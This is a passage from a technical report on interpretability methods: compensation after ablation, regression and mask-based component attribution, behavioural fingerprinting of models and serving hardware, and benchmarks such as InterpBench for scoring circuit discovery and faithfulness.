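The two accounts are compatible in some cases, because a straight line can pass through zero at the dose where the network is intact. A component with such a line would look dormant to Gong and colleagues even though its slope is fixed. On the "Alice" task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test fitted their equation.

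There is less evidence that all compensation works this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The straight line holds only within the normal range of activations. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation Ahmad and colleagues examined, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The mechanisms may therefore differ between tasks, though the two studies also measured compensation differently.

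Compensation can also depend on several routes at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more of these heads were removed, the backup response grew and the heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. Cutting only the direct connections to selected later heads did not produce the same backup response, so patching single connections could miss compensation that appears when the whole component is removed.

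### Removing random subsets

Removing one component at a time misses redundancy, so an investigator might want to remove combinations. Testing every combination is impossible for a large network, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced COAR (component attribution via regression), which tests a random sample of them.

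The program removes a random subset of components, records the output for a particular input, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model:

output ≈ b + w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …

Here kᵢ is 1 if component i stayed in and 0 if the program removed it. The fitted weight wᵢ is the component's score. The investigator adds up the scores of several components to predict the effect of removing them together.

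One test treated the 22,720 convolutional filters in ResNet-50, an image classifier, as the components. A filter is a small set of weights that detects a pattern across an image. In each of 100,000 trials, the program removed 5% of the filters (1,136) by setting their weights to zero. The measured output was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

Shah and colleagues then compared the predictions with the results of new random removals. The average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for the best of four alternatives, which scored filters by removing them one at a time. Gradient times parameter was another of the four. COAR used over four times as many runs as there were filters, but it still beat the alternatives when it was given only a fifth to a half of its data, so its lead doesn't come only from extra computing.

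A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The scores also describe a damaged network, since 5% of the filters were missing in every run. Shah and colleagues state that zeroing a filter pushes later activations outside their usual range and that COAR predicts the effects of zeroing.

In the five-component network, regression over random subsets of A, B and D gives them scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 if each component has a 50% chance of removal. A scores 1.5 because removing it lowers the output by 3 when B is missing and has no effect when B is present, and each case occurs half the time. If the chance of removal is p, A and B each score 3p. The table shows how p affects the predictions.

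| Components removed | True drop in y | Drop predicted with p = 50% | Drop predicted with p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a removal rate of p = 50%, the prediction is right for removing both A and B but wrong for removing only one. With p = 5%, the program rarely removes both, so it almost entirely misses the redundancy. COAR therefore has to remove parts often enough to hit both A and B, or it will give the false impression that they do nothing. A higher removal rate would reveal more redundancy in a real network too, but it might damage the network so badly that we would learn little about the original run.

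The scores can also guide repairs. Shah and colleagues trained a smaller classifier, a ResNet-18, on a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset containing a backdoor. Half of the aeroplane training images had a blue square added, so the network learned to associate the square with aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%.

The researchers scored the network's filters on ten pairs of images, one with the square and one without, to locate the backdoor. They looked for filters whose scores differed most between the two versions, relative to how much the scores varied from image to image. Removing 25 filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than one percentage point.

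Removing those filters disabled most of the backdoor's effect without damaging the network's other abilities, which is good evidence that the backdoor depended on them. It doesn't show that each of the 25 was necessary. Shah and colleagues also knew what the trigger looked like. An investigator searching for an unknown backdoor would not have such pairs of images.

The same approach worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Removing eight filters from the ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. In another classifier, removing 26 filters raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of face images from 47% to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5%.

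### Learning which components to keep

Instead of sampling subsets at random, a program can learn which components to keep. Mask learning does this with settings like those that mixed two checkpoints in the previous section. Here each setting α mixes two activations:

α × (value the component computes) + (1 − α) × (value from the other prompt)

The component works normally at α = 1 and is fully patched at α = 0. Because α can also take values in between, researchers can adjust it with gradients.

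Earlier methods usually added a penalty for keeping components, and finding circuits of different sizes took a separate training run for each. Matryoshka attribution avoids both by training with random budgets, as it did for weights. For a budget k, the program calculates

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

Here sᵢ is the component's score and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The program chooses c so that the settings add up to k. This is a soft version of keeping the k highest-scoring components.

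For example, if three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives settings of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every setting without changing their order, so when the investigator finally keeps only the top k components, each selection contains all the smaller ones.

Arora and colleagues also prove that, if training uses plain gradient descent, the first adjustment to the scores, averaged over the random budgets, is approximately proportional to a weighted version of integrated gradients, minus the mean across components. The weight at a fraction t of the way from baseline to actual value is 6t(1 − t), so the middle of the path counts most. The approximation error shrinks as the number of components grows.

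This weighting can change the ranking. Integrated gradients gives A, B and D scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Applying the weights to the same path gives about 0.94, 0.94 and 1, before subtracting the mean. A and B now score below D because their gradients are non-zero only in the first quarter of the path, where the weight is low. Drawing the budgets differently changes the weights, and one way of drawing them gives ordinary integrated gradients.

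The proof doesn't cover the rest of training. After the first adjustment, the components have different scores, so they no longer move from baseline to actual value together.

Arora and colleagues found that rankings learned on one task could transfer to related ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two attention heads ranked highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. The method also did well on a public benchmark, which this report covers with the other tests that have known answers. Its results mostly matched those of weaker gradient methods for attention heads but differed for feed-forward blocks.

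This kind of ranking favours small sets of components that are sufficient together, so it can place a backup very low. In the five-component network, the best single component to keep is A or B, either of which gives an output of 3. If the program keeps A, the next best addition is D, which raises the output to 4, and B comes last because it adds nothing. If the program keeps B first, A comes last. A and B do the same work, so their positions at opposite ends of the ranking don't mean that one mattered more.

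## Behavioural fingerprints: identifying a part from how it behaves

All the methods so far need access to a network's activations or weights. A customer who pays for a model's answers has neither, but may still want to know which model wrote them. One way to find out is to look for a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern in outputs or routing choices that distinguishes one model or component from others. The investigator records the pattern for each candidate and for the unknown system, then checks which candidate's pattern is closest to the unknown system's.

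Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish fingerprints from watermarks, which a developer plants in a model and later detects with a secret key. A fingerprint needs no preparation because it consists of traits the model already has. But a match is a matter of degree, so the investigator has to choose a cut-off, and with almost any cut-off some unrelated models will pass and some correct ones will fail.

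A match is evidence that a particular model, adapter, expert or serving system was involved, but not of how that system computed the output. Suppose a second version of the five-component network has A = 4x and no B. C receives 4x in both versions, so they give the same output for every input, and an investigator can't tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone. But at x = 1, setting A to its baseline of 0 lowers the output from 4 to 1 in the new version and has no effect in the original, because of B. To discover this difference, the investigator has to intervene on the network or examine its weights.

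### Whole models

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used these biases to fingerprint 165 models. The test used ten simple requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, in each of four languages. Bruckner sent most models each of the 40 prompts 30 times, and collected 326,047 one-word responses for $34.44. When asked in English for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

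Bruckner compared the models' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are two models' answer distributions for one prompt and m is the average of the two, this is

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A model that always answers 42 and one that answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half are about 0.31 apart. The distance between two fingerprints is the average of these results over all the prompts.

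To measure the error rates, Bruckner split each model's responses into two halves. Comparing each model's two halves gave 165 genuine pairs, and comparing halves from different models gave 27,060 impostor pairs. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where false matches and false misses are equally common, was 7.3%. With only eight prompts, which takes about 120 queries, it was 10.6%.

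A real audit would be harder, because the two halves came from the same mix of providers over the same period. When Bruckner compared copies of the same model from different providers, the chance that a genuine pair was closer than an impostor pair fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Bruckner classed ten of the 34 provider pairs as anomalies because they were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner described these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do, which is too strong a claim for that cut-off. The most extreme pair does fit the description, since two providers' copies of a small Llama model were 0.716 apart and the median for different models was 0.463.

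Bruckner argues that a dishonest provider could not easily recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model, because an auditor can reword them endlessly. This assumes the fingerprint survives rewording, which Bruckner leaves to future work. The study also excluded models that always reason before they answer, so its error rates don't apply to them.

### How much a match is worth

With an error rate of 7.3%, the right model passes the test 92.7% of the time and a wrong one passes 7.3% of the time. A match therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate is the right model by 92.7 / 7.3, or about 12.7. The probability that a match is right also depends on how likely the candidate was before the test, so it is not necessarily 92.7%.

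| Before the test | Odds before | Odds after a match | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate is one of two equally likely models | 1 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |
| The candidate is one of 165 equally likely models | 1 to 164 | 12.7 to 164 | 7% |

To see why the second result holds, suppose an investigator tests an endpoint against all 165 models. The right one will probably pass, but so will about 12 of the 164 wrong ones. Choosing the closest candidate should work better than choosing any that passes, but someone would have to measure its error rate separately. Passing a second, independent test would multiply the odds by 12.7 again and raise the probability from 7% to about 50%. Asking the same questions again would not be an independent test, because two models with similar answers will tend to match again.

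The same calculation applies to a failed match. Suppose 5% of endpoints serve a different model from the one they advertise. An endpoint that fails the test then has only about a 40% chance of being one of them, so most accusations would be false. Bruckner cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints deviated from the developer's own weights. If substitution were that common, the chance would be about 87%. Both figures assume the provider substitutes an unrelated model. A cheaper, compressed version of the advertised model would probably have a fingerprint closer to the original's and pass more often.

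### Shared data and shared ancestry

Differences in training data explain much, but not all, of why models have distinct fingerprints. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens and had each one continue the openings of web pages. They then trained a classifier on about a million texts per model to identify which model wrote each text. It was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. For six public models with different training data, accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

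A classifier could still tell apart models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, with 46.1% accuracy. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Accuracy was 39.9% when only the starting weights differed, and the classifier could also distinguish models that differed only in data order. A much simpler classifier that counted word pieces did almost as well on the models with different seeds, so most of the difference was in how often they used particular words. The difference shrank as Suzuki and colleagues extended the training to a trillion tokens.

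So a fingerprint can separate models that have the same documented data and design. But two models can also resemble each other without either having inherited the other's weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 prompts to 32 open models and applied the logit lens near the end of each network to list its 20 highest-scoring next tokens. They scored the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of tokens in both by the number in at least one. Two lists that share 13 of their 20 tokens score 0.48.

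Models trained separately on the same data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their documented bases and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. Some of this overlap comes from words that are common in any context. After Wu and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this effect, the first two averages were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. Each comes from only three pairs, so it is uncertain which is higher, but sharing data can produce as much similarity as sharing weights.

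The fingerprint was better at finding close relatives of a model's base than the exact base. Wu and colleagues tested it on five models that DeepSeek had made by training existing models on the output of R1. The true base was among the two closest candidates in all five cases but ranked first in only one. In the other four, a relative of the base ranked first, such as a version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

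Bruckner also found that later training can hide a model's ancestry. One Nvidia model, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Across all the families, the nearest fingerprint belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing.

### Close relatives and adapters

A developer can change a model's behaviour with an adapter, a small set of trained weights added to those of a base model. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested whether the generated text reveals that an adapter was active. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a compact update to each weight matrix, and varied its strength α:

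weights = base weights + α × adapter's update

The study, published in October 2026, used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, each with one adapter trained on school mathematics and another on harder competition problems. Each model answered 799 general prompts at eight adapter strengths from 0 to 1. The study tested whether a classifier could distinguish each strength from the base model and from the next lower strength.

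The same study compared models from different families, models within a family, and distilled models, which learn to imitate a larger one. The table gives the accuracy for a single response, based only on words and short character sequences. The adapter rows are averages over both adapters and all strengths.

| Candidates | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from eight families | 80% | 12.5% |
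| Mistral NeMo 12B and a smaller model distilled from it | 99% | 50% |
| Two releases of Mistral Small | 94% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B with and without an adapter | 70% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with and without an adapter | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B at neighbouring adapter strengths | 57% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at neighbouring adapter strengths | 52% | 50% |

Closely related models can produce dissimilar text. The distilled Mistral model's text was almost perfectly distinguishable from its teacher's, while two sizes of Llama 3.1 were about as hard to tell apart as one of those models was from the same model with an adapter added.

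At 60% accuracy, a single response multiplies the odds by only 60/40, or 1.5. If errors were independent and equally common in both directions, about 30 responses would, on average, provide as much evidence as one match in Bruckner's test. At 52% accuracy, it would take about 800.

Modarres and colleagues' results support the claim that an adapter changed the model's text, and that stronger adapters changed it more. The results don't show that the text reveals which of several adapters was active, because the study never tried to distinguish adapters on the same base model. The classifier also chose from a fixed list of candidates, so it would assign an unfamiliar model to one of them. An investigator with access to the activations may be able to learn more, since Minder and colleagues used activation differences to identify what a model had been fine-tuned on.

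Accuracy also depends on the task. On a new set of prompts, a classifier using all the types of evidence in the study identified which of the eight families had written the response for 95% of pieces of advice, but only 36% of rewritten passages and 39% of summaries of supplied notes. Rewriting and summarising leave the model less freedom in what to write. On the main prompts, accuracy fell from 81% to 56% after another model paraphrased each response and a program removed the first and last words, formatting, capitals and punctuation.

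### Experts

*RouteMark* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints the experts inside a single model to detect whether someone has reused one without permission. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on each of five image datasets, including photographs of scenes, cars and house numbers. Each expert is the difference between a fine-tuned copy's weights and the original's. They then merged the experts into one model, which averages them in its attention layers and uses a router in each feed-forward block to assign them mixing weights that add up to 1.

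RouteMark uses the router's scores from before they become weights. The investigator runs all five datasets through the model and, for each expert, layer and dataset, computes

centred score = expert's average routing score − average score of all experts

The first part of an expert's fingerprint is its table of centred scores, with a row for each dataset and a column for each layer. The second part is a preference profile, which shows the datasets on which the router favours the expert. The investigator calculates this profile by adding up each row and applying softmax to the five totals. For example, totals of 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give a profile of about 65% for the first dataset and 9% for each of the others.

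To compare two experts, RouteMark measures the cosine (the similarity in direction) between their score tables and subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their profiles from 1. The final score is the average of the two similarities. The paper's formula for the first is

½ (1 − cosine)

This is a distance, because it is 0 for identical tables and 1 for opposite ones. Two identical experts would get a final score of ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, but He and colleagues report 1.000 for experts whose behaviour has not changed. They probably used ½ (1 + cosine), which gives 1 in that case. That formula also fits their scores for different experts. If five experts have score tables of similar size, centring makes the average cosine between them −¼. If their profiles also don't overlap, the average final score would be about 0.19, and most of the reported scores are below 0.20.

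He and colleagues then altered the merged model and compared its experts with the originals. In the last three rows of the table, the experts had also been fine-tuned further.

| Alteration | Average similarity of reused experts to their originals |
|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | 0.948 |
| Removing half the weights | 0.914 |
| Deleting one expert | 0.944 |
| Adding two experts | 0.942 |
| Replacing one expert | 0.941 |

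For most reused experts, the correct match scored more than 0.6 above the next best. New experts resembled all the originals about equally, with the best match scoring at most 0.103 above the next, so the method would not misclassify them as reused.

Comparing the weights directly worked much worse. Reordering an expert's internal units moves its weights without changing what it computes. This reduced the weight similarity to almost 0 but left the RouteMark score at 1.000. The pruning result is harder to believe. He and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.000 between the model's full set of weights before and after removing the smallest 30%. Setting the smallest entries of a long vector to zero normally changes its direction very little, so the similarity should have stayed near 1.

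The experiments also lack an important control, a comparison of several experts trained separately on the same dataset. Every new expert came from a dataset that none of the originals had used, such as traffic signs or handwritten digits. If a competitor independently trained an expert on house numbers, the router would probably favour it on the same images as the original, and the two fingerprints might match. RouteMark may therefore be identifying an expert's task rather than its origin.

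RouteMark also requires access to the suspect model's routing scores, which the owner may refuse to share. Its fingerprint averages over whole datasets, so unlike a log of the run, it doesn't show which expert the router favoured for a particular answer.

### Inference engines and hardware

The same weights can give different answers on different machines. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix calculation whose exact result is 1. An Nvidia A100 processor returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

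Differences like these accumulate through a large model and can change its answer when two options are almost tied. When Wimbauer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the probability of "Yes" was 38% on one system and 56% on another.

This study, published in May 2026, used 30 systems built from four inference engines (the software that schedules requests and runs the model), six implementations of attention and three Nvidia processors. Three small models ran on each system and responded to four kinds of prompt, chosen to strain different stages of the computation. The models had to recall a rare string of characters, answer yes-or-no questions, find a number in a long text, or repeat something 100 times. Classifiers learned to identify each part of the system from the responses.

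The table averages the results over the three models. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. At temperatures above zero, Wimbauer and colleagues asked each question 50 times.

| Part of the system | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
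| Attention implementation | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| Processor | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The task behind the perfect scores was fairly easy, because each system's answers at temperature zero did not vary from run to run and the classifier only had to recognise which of 30 known sets of answers it was seeing. When the test systems handled a different number of requests at once from the training systems, accuracy in identifying the processor fell to 97% with Qwen2.5-7B and 68% with Qwen3-4B. Using different non-zero temperatures for training and testing reduced it to between 34% and 42%, which is close to guessing.

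The method also requires the investigator to know the model and its standing instructions, and to run copies of it on the candidate systems. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this infeasible for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The effect matters even to an investigator who has the weights and no interest in the hardware. If the model gave its original answer on an H100 and the investigator reruns the prompt on an A100, the answer may change if the top candidates were nearly tied, even though the model is unaltered. The investigator should therefore check that the unaltered model still gives the original answer, preferably on the same engine and processor, before ablating or patching anything.

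## Tests with known answers, and what proofs rule out

Nobody knows which components of an ordinary network are responsible for a given output, so it is hard to confirm that a tracing method has found the right ones. Several studies have compared their results with the 26 heads that handle the "Alice" task, but Wang and colleagues found those heads by intervening, so a match shows only that two methods agree. Other published circuits are worse standards. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a circuit that other researchers had identified for completing the documentation of Python functions. On new prompts, that circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 34% of the time.

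### Networks with a planted mechanism

When researchers build a mechanism into a network themselves, they know which parts a tracing method should find. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program directly into the weights of a transformer, without any training. One example program calculates what fraction of the preceding tokens were "x". In the compiled network, the first feed-forward block marks each "x", and the second attention layer averages the marks. The first attention layer and the last feed-forward block do nothing, and are there only because the architecture alternates the two kinds of layer. A tracing method that credits either one is wrong.

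Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable in the program has its own reserved part of the residual stream. A method could do well on compiled networks and still fail on a network that packs many signals into the same space.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 small, ordinary-looking transformers trained to contain known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the "Alice" task. Each part of a known circuit is assigned a component in the network. The training procedure replaces the value of one part with its value on another input, makes the corresponding replacement in the assigned component, and penalises the network if its output differs from the circuit's.

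An earlier version of this training stopped there, so the unassigned components could still affect the output. When Gupta and colleagues replaced their activations, the output often changed. The group's stricter version also replaces these activations during training and penalises any change in the output. They trained each of the main networks until it passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

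Even this answer key depends on the type of ablation. Replacing an unassigned component's activation with its average had no effect, but replacing it with zero sometimes had one. The training allows these components to add a constant to the output, and zero ablation removes that constant.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five ways of finding circuits. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a connection in the planted circuit above one outside it. ACDC, which tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much, scored best. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain attribution patching did poorly. Learning a mask over components was also worse than ACDC, although the two had performed about equally in earlier comparisons based on hand-identified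 circuits.

These rankings may partly reflect how the test networks were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Small gradients would put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. Each network is also tiny and does only one task. Gupta and colleagues suggest treating the collection as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the circuits in these networks is unlikely to find one in a large language model.

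All of these tests measure whether a method finds the right components, but not whether anyone can explain what those components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on the same networks to test explanations of the components and their connections.

### Scoring circuits without an answer key

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, uses pretrained language models, so it mostly lacks known correct answers to check results against. Its circuit track measures how well a model still performs a task when only the highest-ranked components or connections work normally. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, and in each one the intact model is at least 75% accurate.

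| Task | Models | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | 4 |
| Addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits | Llama | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 3 |
| Easier school science questions | Gemma, Llama | 2 |
| Harder school science questions | Llama | 1 |

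Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a second prompt with a different answer. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give the benchmark's definition of faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, and m(nothing) is its value when the whole network is patched. A circuit with f = 1 gives the right answer the same logit advantage as the full model does. The benchmark plots f against circuit size for circuits from 0.1% to 50% of the network.

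It then reduces the curve to two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better.

The two scores favor different circuits. Suppose three components contribute 4, −3 and 2 to a logit difference, for a total of 3. One method ranks the components from most to least helpful, and another ranks them by the size of their effect, ignoring sign. The table shows each method's faithfulness as the circuit grows, using simple averages instead of areas.

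| Order | f with one component | f with two | f with three | Average f | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful first: 4, 2, −3 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| Largest first: 4, −3, 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The first order would score better on CPR and the second on CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying a component with a strong negative effect. That can happen, and adding the −3 in the second row does move f further from 1, but adding the 2 instead moves it further still. CMD is the better choice for explaining the whole computation, including the parts with a negative effect on the answer.

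In a 2025 competition built on the benchmark, three teams submitted eight methods. Averaging the results of four existing methods gave the best CPR scores. Discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data gave the best CMD scores. On the names task in GPT-2, the averaging method scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD. No single set of circuits can have both scores, because if f averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The method must have selected different circuits for each score, presumably by ranking connections by how helpful they were for CPR and by the size of their effects for CMD.

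In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution ranked first on the official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it beat the runner-up by 46% to 343% on individual combinations.

Circuits that copied the model's behaviour perfectly at every size would score only about 1, so an average of 5.6 means that these circuits preferred the right answer several times more strongly than the full model did. This is possible because a logit difference has no upper limit and a circuit can leave out components that oppose the right answer. Arora and colleagues also trained their method to maximise the logit difference, which is the quantity the benchmark measures. The result is strong evidence that the method finds components that support an answer. But the same circuits would do badly as copies of the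 original computation, with a CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking. Training the method to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it might greatly reduce the CMD.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out that the logit difference is unbounded, so very high values at some sizes can hide low values at others, and that a random ranking earns a CPR of about 0.25. Circuits built from a random ranking do almost nothing until they contain half the network. After that, f rises from 0 to 1 only because the circuit is approaching the whole model, so the area under the curve is a triangle of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Circuits smaller than a tenth of the network cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so they have little effect on the score even though they are the ones a person could hope to understand.

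As an alternative, they propose compactness, which measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer to the other prompt's answer and gives the step from 0.1% to 1% of the network as much weight as the step from 10% to 100%. Matryoshka attribution mostly loses its lead on this measure, where it either beats integrated gradients or scores slightly below it, depending on the type of component. Two mask-learning methods trained for a single circuit size had high CPRs but lower compactness than gradient times difference, so a high CPR doesn't guarantee that a method can find small circuits.

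The benchmark also includes a test on InterpBench networks, and the results don't agree with the faithfulness scores. For example, Arad and colleagues list one version of attribution patching that uses average activations as its baseline and another that uses integrated gradients with a second prompt. The first was better at finding planted circuits, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.71 for the second and 0.44 for a random ranking. But on the pretrained models, the second had the better CMD in 10 of the 11 columns of results. These results may not contradict each other, since the networks are very different, but they do mean that neither test can replace the other.

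### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether researchers can at least use faithfulness to choose the better of two circuits. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained models, including the names task. For each pair of same-size circuits, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing each circuit's output probabilities with the full model's. Then they measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer (or, on one task, an acceptable answer) on 100 other prompts. If the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts, they called the pair misranked.

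For the first measurement, Geng and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages, zeros or activations from other prompts. For the second, they used only activations from other prompts. The table shows the results for circuits that four discovery methods found in the pretrained models. The losses are in percentage points of performance on the new prompts, averaged over the misranked pairs.

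| Discovery method | Misranked, with values from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, with zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Mask learning on connections | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The loss of 11.75 points is serious, but it comes from comparing two kinds of ablation. It shows that a circuit's score with zeros is a poor guide to its score with realistic activations. When both measurements used realistic activations, the average loss was under 2 points. Each prompt had three replacement texts, so where a prompt has one answer, a loss of 1 point is about three answers out of 300. Many of these misrankings may therefore be close calls or noise, but some were not. Among circuits that Geng and colleagues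 made by swapping parts of published ones, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points even with realistic activations.

Faithfulness measured by setting components to zero also ranked altered circuits above planted ones. In one InterpBench network, it ranked the wrong circuit higher in 72% of the comparisons with the planted circuit, with an average loss of 61 points. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that setting unassigned components to zero can change the output of these networks. Measuring faithfulness with a logit difference or a difference in probabilities didn't solve the problem, and in thousands of comparisons all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher.

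Geng and colleagues blame the replaced activations, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they restored some of the original activations outside both circuits for 100 misranked pairs, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the affected components' missing inputs was enough.

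This shows that the ranking depends on what surrounds the circuit. It is weaker evidence that the original activations favour the better circuit, because a search with 50 attempts has many chances to reverse a close ranking. A useful control would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many rankings it reverses.

The choice of ablation can also change which discovery method looks best. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues in which changing the ablation used to measure faithfulness could reverse the ranking of methods. The toolkit therefore reports six different checks on each circuit. The benchmark avoids part of the problem by testing every method with the same ablation, but the ablation a method uses to find its circuits still affects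 its score. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CPR of 0.29 when it used average activations and 1.20 when it used a second prompt. The order reversed in Qwen-2.5, with 0.71 for averages and 0.26 for the second prompt.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a better measure of faithfulness would not always identify a single circuit, as the five-component network proves. Setting B to its baseline leaves the circuit A, C, D, E, which gives the full output of 4. Setting A to its baseline instead leaves B, C, D, E, which also gives 4. Both circuits have f = 1 and the same size, and removing any component from either one lowers its output. Removing either circuit from the full network lowers the output to 0, so a test for necessity can't distinguish them.

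Keeping only the components that the two circuits share doesn't help. With just C, D and E working normally, C receives 0 from both A and B, and the output is 1. An accurate explanation has to include the fact that C needs A or B, which a single list of components cannot represent.

This proof assumes that the network contains redundancy and that the investigator judges circuits by the outputs they preserve. Both assumptions often hold in practice. Geng and colleagues ran attribution patching with integrated gradients 30 times on each InterpBench network, using different prompts each time. In six of the ten networks, this produced 30 different circuits of the same size, all of which matched the full model's answers almost perfectly (an average of 100.00%). The planted circuits scored between 97.3% and 100%, so choosing the best-performing circuit would often mean rejecting the planted one.

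Circuits that differ by a few connections may still describe much the same mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, cite stronger evidence from a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues (a group unconnected with UNPACK). Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with little overlap and found structurally distinct ones that were faithful to the same task.

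Sheng and Fu show that the overlap between circuits also depends on how it is measured. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap was low for groups of connections, sometimes close to what random selection would give, but high for the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. A fixed rule for breaking ties can select the same heads in both models even if nothing about the models favours those heads.

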